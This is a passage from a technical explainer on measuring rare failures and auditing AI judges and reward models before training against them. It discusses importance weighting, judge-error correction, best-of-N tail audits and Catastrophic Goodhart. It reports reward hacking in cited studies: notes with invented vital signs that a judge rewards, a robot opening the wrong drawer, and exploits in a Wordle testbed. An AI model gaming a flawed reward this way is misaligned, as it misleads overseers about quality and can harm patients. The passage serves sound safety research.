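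If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed, the effective sample size is the actual sample size multiplied by e^(−300 × 0.04), or about 0.000006. A million notes would then be as informative as six equally weighted ones. For a 50-token text with the same variation per token, the factor is about 0.14, which is still usable. Yang and colleagues tested texts of at most 50 tokens, so their results don't show how the method would work for full clinical notes.

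Errors in the recorded probabilities accumulate in the same way. If a system overstates every token's probability under π by 1%, the weight of a 300-token note will be about 20 times too large.

Mixing the original and steered models at every token only weakly limits the weight of a whole note. If half of each token's probability comes from the original model, each token multiplies the weight by at most 2, so the limit for 300 tokens is 2³⁰⁰. The weight of the whole note stays below 2 if one of the two models, chosen at random before the note begins, writes all of it. Switching to the original model after a few tokens also helps, because only the tokens before the switch affect the weight, but it works only if the opening words can make the later failure more likely.

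### High effective sample size, poor estimates

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) shows how badly weighting can work for full-length answers. Five systems each answered the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. GPT-5 supplied the true quality scores, and a much cheaper model acted as the judge. The paper tested whether weighting the first system's answers could recover the ranking of the others. It estimated average quality, which is easier to estimate than the rate of a rare failure, but it used the same kind of weights.

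For the three systems that differed most from the first, the effective sample size was less than 1% of the actual sample size. The researchers smoothed the weights by making them depend on the judge's score, which raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95%. But the weighted estimates still put only 47% of pairs of systems in the right order, about the same as guessing. Generating new answers from each system and scoring them with a judge corrected on a small set of labels gave the right order 94% of the time.

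They explain this with a lower limit on the standard error. Choose a set of outputs that the target model typically writes. Let a be its probability under the target model and b its probability under the model that supplied the samples. The standard error is then at least

(s·a/√(b·n)) · √(1 + V).

Here s is the smallest standard deviation of the true score for any output in the set, and V now measures how uneven the unsmoothed weights are within the set. With n = 5,000, s = 0.3, a = 0.9 and V = 0, the limit is 0.004 if the sampled model writes such outputs 80% of the time and 0.12 if it writes them once in a thousand outputs. Smoothing can make the weights look even without adding information about outputs missing from the sample.

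The researchers emphasize this lack of coverage, but it seems to be only part of the problem. The first system's answers fell within the other systems' typical ranges 19% to 49% of the time, which by itself would at most roughly double the standard error. They report a total increase of 24 to 61 times, so most of the increase probably comes from V. The recorded probabilities were also unreliable. One of the five systems was an exact copy of the first, so its weights should all have been equal, giving an effective sample size of 100%, but before smoothing it was only 26%.

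A team that can run the model it wants to measure can avoid all these problems by sampling from that model directly. Weighting is then worth considering only for failures too rare to find that way, preferably with short texts or proposals that change only the opening tokens.

### When a judge decides what counts as a failure

All of these methods check thousands of outputs, so they need an automatic way to recognize a failure. Angell and colleagues used a language-model judge and list its mistakes as a possible source of error. More samples give a more precise estimate of how often the judge reports a failure, but they don't correct the judge's mistakes.

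In the clinical example, the original judge gave full marks to a note with invented vital signs. If the team defines a failure as a low score from that judge, the estimated rate of this fault will be close to zero, however well the team samples. The team needs a separate check, such as a stronger model that compares every number with the transcript, though that check will also make mistakes.

False alarms can outnumber rare failures. Suppose 0.01% of notes are failures, and the check catches 80% of them but also flags 0.1% of good notes. It then flags about 0.108% of all notes, more than ten times the true failure rate, and over 90% of the flags are wrong.

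A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of flagged notes and divides the result by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. With exact inputs, it gives the true rate of 0.01%. But if the team estimates the false-alarm rate at 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the result is 0.0225%, more than twice the true rate. Measuring the false-alarm rate that precisely would take hundreds of thousands of labels, so this correction is of little use for rare failures.

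Some failures in a steered sample may be more blatant than those the original model produces, so a check that catches nearly all the steered failures could still miss many of the original model's.

### Labelling flagged and unflagged outputs

A more reliable correction uses the true reward on a sample of outputs. The expert has to label some unflagged outputs as well as flagged ones, because checking only flagged outputs would find the judge's false alarms but not the failures it missed. The team decides in advance how likely each output is to be labeled, then weights each label by the inverse of that probability.

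Landesberg and Narayan use an estimator of this kind. Let fᵢ be the automatic verdict on output i, yᵢ the expert's verdict and eᵢ the probability that the output receives a label. For n outputs drawn from the model itself, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) · [Σ fᵢ + Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)/eᵢ],

where the second sum covers only the labelled outputs. It corrects the automatic count in both directions, and the result is unbiased if every output has some chance of receiving a label.

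Suppose a team draws 10,000 notes and the check flags 100 of them. The expert labels all the flagged notes and a random 200 of the others.

| Group | Notes | Labelled | Real failures found | Notes that each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 60 | 1 |
| Unflagged | 9,900 | 200 | 1 | 49.5 |

The estimated failure rate is (60 + 49.5)/10,000, or about 1.1%. The unweighted rate among labelled notes is higher, at 61/300 or about 20%, mostly because the team labelled every flagged note.

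The same labels also give an estimate of how often the check is wrong. It raised 40 false alarms, and the one failure it missed represents 49.5 notes, so its estimated error rate is 89.5/10,000, or 0.9%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 41/300, or 14%. For the judge the team plans to train against, the expert's labels can instead be used to estimate how often it overrates a note by more than a chosen amount.

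These error rates apply only to the model that wrote the notes, because training can make the outputs that the judge overrates more common.

The estimate of 1.1% is also uncertain, because a single note supplies almost half of it. With one failure among 200 unflagged notes, the 95% interval for the total failure rate runs from roughly 0.6% to 3.3%. The team can narrow the interval by labelling a larger share of the unflagged notes that look suspicious for some other reason. If a second judge disputes 500 of the unflagged notes, the expert could label 100 of those and 100 of the other 9,400. Each missed failure the expert finds in the disputed group would then count as 5 notes instead of 49.5, but each one found in the larger group would count as 94.

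An interval that ignores the judge's errors can consistently miss the true value. Landesberg and Narayan found that 95% intervals based on uncorrected judge scores never contained the true average quality in 50 repetitions. Intervals based on the corrected estimate contained it about 95% of the time, provided they also allowed for uncertainty in the correction.

If a team drew its outputs from a proposal, it can combine both kinds of weighting by multiplying each output's contribution by π(x)/q(x). It can also reuse labels on envelope samples this way if it knows each text's probability under both distributions. For long notes, those ratios make the estimate unstable again. It is usually better to draw the notes from the model itself and vary only each note's chance of being labeled, because the team sets that chance and knows it exactly.

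Notes from an adversarial search can help correct the judge, but they can't be used in this estimate because nobody knows how likely the search was to produce them.

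## Deciding whether the corrected judge is safe to optimize against

A corrected judge may still have errors that training will exploit. Before the main training run, a team can test a trial model, examine the outputs the judge scores highest, and then check whether the judge's scores mean the same thing for the new model as for the old one.

### Fresh labels from a trial model

The most direct check is to train a trial model against the corrected judge, at the optimization pressure planned for the main run, and have the expert label a new batch of its outputs. The team can't reuse the labels from the correction, because the judge was changed to match them. If the team overwrote the judge's scores, the judge and the expert agree on those outputs by construction. If an editor rewrote the checklist, the editor chose the new rules to fit those labels.

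If 60 independent outputs contain no failures, the trial model's failure rate is below 4.9% with 95% confidence. Labeling them takes ten hours at ten minutes each. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 outputs with no failures, or about 50 hours of labeling.

The limit applies only to the model that wrote the outputs. Sixty clean outputs from the base model would give the same 4.9% limit, but training can make a fault far more common than that.

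Even a second training run against the same judge produces a different model. In the clinical experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues, finding no severe fabrications in 64 notes from one model would have put that model's rate of severe fabrications below 4.6%, but the rate in repeat runs with the same checklist was about 8%. A team should therefore label outputs from the model it intends to release, or from several trial runs if it plans to train again.

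Some of the new labels should cover base-model outputs for the same prompts. A model that has gone from writing good, concise notes to writing mediocre, padded ones may make no gross errors, and only a comparison with the base model would reveal the decline.

### The top of the judge's scale

The next check needs no training run and matters most to a team that plans to use best-of-N. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, base it on an identity for V(N), the average true reward of the output that best-of-N selects:

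V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du.

Here u is an output's rank by judge score among the base model's outputs for the same prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Q(u) is the average true reward of outputs at that rank. If there are no ties, the ranks of N independent drafts are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The highest rank is below u only if all N ranks are, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density N·u^(N−1) for the highest rank, and averaging Q over this density gives V(N).

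In best-of-N sampling with N = 64, the selected output has a 47% chance (1 − 0.99^64) of coming from the top 1% of the judge's scores, but the judge's average accuracy depends almost entirely on the other 99% of outputs.

An extra draft changes the result only if it outscores the best draft so far. More drafts can therefore lower the true reward only if Q falls over some range of scores, where higher-scoring outputs are worse on average. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) has at most one peak, and the team can stop at the first N where another draft no longer raises V(N).

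Gui and colleagues summarize the top of the scale with the *tail excess*, the average of Q(u) − μ over all ranks above a cutoff τ, where μ is the average true reward of an ordinary draft:

T = (1/(1 − τ)) · ∫_τ^1 (Q(u) − μ) du.

If T is negative, the drafts the judge rates highest are worse than drafts picked at random. A positive T is reassuring but doesn't rule out a decline, because Q can fall from its peak and stay above μ.

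To estimate T for the top 1%, a team could generate 100 drafts for each of 50 prompts, then have the expert label the highest-scoring draft and one random draft for each prompt. This takes 100 labels and 5,000 judge scores. The judge scores would cost about $250 at the price Croxford and colleagues reported.

Rarer faults can remain hidden. If two judges differ only in the top fraction δ of their scores, their values of V(N) differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of the true reward. For a fault in the top 0.1%, this limit is 1% of the range at N = 10, 6% at N = 64 and 63% at N = 1,000. The fault therefore has little effect on V(N) until N approaches 1/δ.

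Training can reach the same fault much sooner because it also depends on the size of the score gaps. In the small model with ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, best-of-64 returns a bad output 6% of the time, compared with 96% for a tilt at β = 10. So a good result for the top 1% of base-model outputs is weak evidence about a strong training run and can't replace labels from a trial model.

### Large errors and the limit of best-of-N

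The effect of increasing N further depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. Suppose its score is the true reward plus an independent error with density p, and each output is either good (true reward 1) or bad (true reward 0). To score s, a good output needs an error of s − 1 and a bad one needs an error of s. The odds that an output with score s is good are therefore the original odds multiplied by p(s − 1)/p(s).

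For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, this ratio is e^((2s−1)/(2σ²)), which grows without limit as s increases. For Laplace errors, whose density is proportional to e^(−|t|/b), the ratio is constant at e^(1/b) once s is above 1. For errors with a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t, the ratio approaches 1 as s increases. An error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so an extreme score provides almost no information about quality.

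If half of the base model's outputs are good, the share of good outputs among those that best-of-N selects behaves as follows.

| Judge's error | Share of good outputs as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Approaches 100% |
| Laplace, with b = 1 | Levels off at 73% |
| Student's t | Eventually returns to 50% |
| Normal, but more variable for bad outputs | Eventually falls to 0% |

In the last row, the error is no longer independent of the true reward. This case seems closest to a judge that grades good notes consistently but bad ones erratically. In one simulation where errors were larger for worse outputs, the judge ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, but best-of-N still got worse after N = 32.

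When a judge's errors have heavy tails, the best N can be small. Gui and colleagues calculated it for Student's t errors with half of the outputs good, and got 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and between 22 and 24 for five. In their simulations, when the judge's scores correlated better with the true reward, the true reward peaked at a larger N and fell less afterwards, but it still fell.

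A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent a model from exploiting the judge's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if those errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average judge score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, with almost no gain in true reward. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

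For example, suppose a base-model output scores above t with probability 1/t². A model that scores above 10,000 on one output in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises the average score by at least 10 with a KL divergence from the base model of only about 0.01. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, the same change would require a divergence of about 10.

More hopefully, Kwa and colleagues also show that weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. The scores of the two open reward models they examined mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best text they found in 1% of its outputs would have a KL divergence of about 13, and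 its average score would rise by less than 0.03.

A judge with a fixed scale can't produce arbitrarily high scores, so it can't fail in quite this way. It can still fail badly, as in the small model, where the judge scored every output 0 or 1. The errors that matter most may not be independent of the true reward either. For example, inventing vital signs raises the judge's score and lowers the true reward.

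### How often real reward models fail at the top

Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks: programming, mathematics, science, general knowledge and instruction following. For each prompt, they used 32 answers from existing data whose correctness was known. Only six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model had a negative tail excess in the top eighth of scores, and all six were on the programming task, MBPP+.

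The failures on programming were sometimes large. With InternLM2-7B, taking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave 17 percentage points fewer correct answers than picking one at random. With Eurus-7B, accuracy was highest when choosing from 2 programs and about six points lower when choosing from 32. The highest-scoring incorrect programs tended to look more polished than other incorrect ones. They were longer, and more of them had valid syntax and a written description of the function.

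In a separate test with 256 answers to each math problem, only one of 16 combinations of task, reward model and input format showed a clear decline. In that combination, the reward model received the answer without the question. Putting a placeholder for the question in the usual chat format removed the clear decline, so the unusual format may have partly caused it.

These results are good evidence that many reward models have no serious fault at the top of their scale within the budgets tested, so stronger selection won't necessarily backfire. In programming, however, six of the 13 reward models failed.

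Training doesn't lead models to exploit every flaw either. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes seven attempts to make a small language model exploit flawed scores in a word game, but none of the final models did. In the early attempts, exploiting the flaw scored only 0.03 to 0.04 points more than playing well. A later setup raised this advantage to about 1.2 points, and the exploit appeared during training but disappeared by the end.

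The results on the 65 combinations can't rule out much rarer errors because, by the limit above, a fault in the top 0.1% of scores can change the result of best-of-32 by at most about 3% of the reward's range. The tasks also had answers that a program or an answer key could check, which clinical notes lack.

Gui and colleagues then tested whether they could use the audit to choose a better N. They split the prompts for each combination in half. If the tail excess was negative in one half, they picked the N that worked best in that half and tried it on the other. Otherwise they kept N = 32. This raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points for the six failing combinations and by an average of 0.85 points over all 65 combinations (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68).

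A softer selection rule, which favoured high-ranked answers without always taking the top one, did about as well, with gains of 9.2 and 0.7 points. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as the tail excess at predicting where a cap would help, so a simple accuracy test would have caught most of the problem for these reward models, though the tail excess adds information about which values of N are risky.

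The audit's result is specific to both the judge and the model whose outputs were audited. On programming problems, the tail excess for Eurus-7B was +0.130 on answers from Llama-3-8B and −0.127 on answers from Claude 3 Haiku. A team that audits the base model's outputs should repeat the audit on the trained model's outputs before applying best-of-N to them.

### Does the calibration carry over?

Landesberg and Narayan provide a test of whether a judge's scores keep their meaning when the model changes. They call it a *transport audit*.

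1. Use labelled outputs from the original model to fit a function f that converts a judge score into a predicted true reward.
2. Collect 50 to 200 new labels on outputs from the new model.
3. For each output, subtract the prediction from the expert's score. The difference is the *residual*.
4. Test whether the average residual is zero.

The audit covered four chatbot systems. The calibration carried over to a copy of the original system, a larger model, and the original model with a different prompt. It failed for a system designed to give unhelpful answers, where the predictions were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate programming test, the predictions were 0.065 too high when GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers.

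Nobody had trained these systems against the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how well the audit works after such training. But the calculation still applies, so if f is accurate on average for the base model but too high for the trained model, part of the improvement in the judge's scores isn't real.

Passing the audit is necessary for trusting the judge's average score on the new model, but it isn't enough to make further optimization safe. Suppose 5% of the trained model's notes contain invented vital signs, and the judge overrates each of these by 0.5 while underrating the rest by 0.026. The average residual is about zero, but further training would still favour notes with invented vital signs.

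A small sample can also miss a rare error that no opposite error cancels. If the judge overrates 1% of notes by 0.5, the average residual changes by only 0.005. With 100 labels and a residual standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of that average is 0.02, four times the change.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest a stricter version that sorts outputs into ten groups by score and checks each group. If all the invented notes in the first example are in the top group, they make up half of it, and its average residual is about −0.24. With 200 labels, that group contains about 20 notes, usually enough to detect a difference of this size. This check helps less if the faulty notes are spread across the scale.

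### Will a known fault grow?

If the team already knows about a fault, it can check before training whether the corrected judge still encourages it by subtracting the average score of all outputs from the average score of outputs with the fault. Under an exact tilt, this difference is the initial growth rate of the logarithm of the fault's share as β rises from zero. If the difference is positive, the fault starts to spread, even if the best outputs score higher still.

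Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, tested this rule on robots. They trained a robot-control model to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scored camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success raised the success rate without clearly changing the wrong-drawer rate.

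The reward model had looked accurate because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but it scored a random success above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time. Most failed attempts made little progress and scored low, so opening the wrong drawer scored well above average. The rule predicted correctly in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it. In a block-stacking task, it flagged one of three arrangements of the blocks. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, and didn't raise it in the other two.

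A clinical team could have the corrected judge score several notes with invented vital signs and compare those scores with the average for notes on the same visit. The notes with invented vital signs need to score below that average, not just below a perfect note. Otherwise, training may replace poor notes with ones that contain invented vital signs. This check takes little work, but it covers only faults that the team can already illustrate.

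### When a check fails or the labels run out

The simplest response is to optimize less. In the small model with ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, lowering β from 10 to 5 reduces the share of bad outputs from 96% to 13%, and lowering β to 3 reduces it to 2%. For best-of-N, going from 64 drafts to 10 reduces the share from 6% to 1%. Optimizing less also gives up some of the real improvement, but it needs no new labels.

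Another option is pessimistic selection, which lowers the scores of outputs that the judge may not assess reliably. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict a reward model's internal activations on typical answers. When the network predicts an answer's activations badly, the answer is probably unusual, so the method subtracts a penalty from its score. Training the network requires prompts and model answers but no labels.

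They trained the network on mathematics problems from GSM8K and tested it on GSM8K and two other sets of reasoning problems. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers.

| Selection rule | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
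| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, choosing the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score, so including the reward model made the results worse. Yu and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one by Audrey Huang and colleagues, which keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the base model's. The earlier method avoids the decline as N grows, but it struggles to beat ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

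Pessimism of this kind works only if the bad outputs look unusual, so an invented but normal blood pressure might receive almost no penalty.

If the team can collect more labels, it can correct the judge again using the failures found in the checks. It then needs another fresh batch to test the result, and repeating the test makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time and the team requires 20 clean outputs. The model has a 12% chance of passing one test, but a 48% chance of passing at least one of five if the corrections don't change its failure rate. A team that expects several rounds should require more clean outputs in each.

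During the main run, the team can save the model at intervals, label fresh outputs from each saved version, and stop when quality falls. In the clinical experiment, stopping the models trained with base-model labels after 32 updates instead of 64 would have avoided most of the damage.

Detecting such a fall by comparing overall scores takes many labels. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between the mean scores of two batches of 20 has a standard error of 0.063, nearly as large as the fall of 0.074 between those two points. Counting a specific fault can be more sensitive. The rate of severe fabrications was 15% after 64 updates, so a batch of 20 would have had a 96% chance of containing at least one.

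### Warning signs

Several changes during training are reasons to pause and collect more labels.

- **The judge's score rises, but newly labelled quality doesn't.** The judge's score rose in the clinical experiment even for the models that got worse.
- **One type of fault becomes more common while the success rate improves.** The drawer-opening robot did this. In the Wordle experiment, a model deliberately trained to exploit the score solved 64.5% of games instead of 53.0%, but a measure that gave more credit for quick solutions fell from 0.245 to 0.207.
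- **Repeated training runs against the same judge give very different fault rates.** One good run may then have been luck.
- **The model's outputs move far from those of the original model.** In the Wordle experiment, the effective sample size for importance weighting fell to zero for every exploiting model tested. It also fell to 0.03 for a model that had genuinely improved, so a large change is a reason to check the outputs but isn't proof of reward hacking.

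The Wordle results come from one small model and a single random seed, so the exact values are a poor guide for other systems.

### Why no sample certifies a larger budget

Passing every check supports optimization only up to the strength the team tested. Gui and colleagues prove that for any best-of-N curve measured up to a budget K, another judge could give almost the same results up to K, even though its results return to the average at larger budgets. The two judges differ only on outputs too rare to affect the results at K.

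For example, a fault that affects one output in a million can change the result of best-of-1,000 by at most 0.1% of the reward's range. A team that measured the whole curve up to N = 1,000 would probably not notice it. But at N = 1,000,000, best-of-N would select a faulty output 63% of the time if the judge ranked such outputs first.

Fitting a distribution to the judge's errors doesn't solve this problem. If nearly all the errors are normally distributed but a tiny fraction come from a heavy-tailed distribution, the heavy tail still determines the outcome once optimization is strong enough. Making that fraction smaller only increases the amount of optimization this takes. A team that raises N or β, or trains for longer than in the trial, therefore needs new labels for outputs from the more strongly optimized model.
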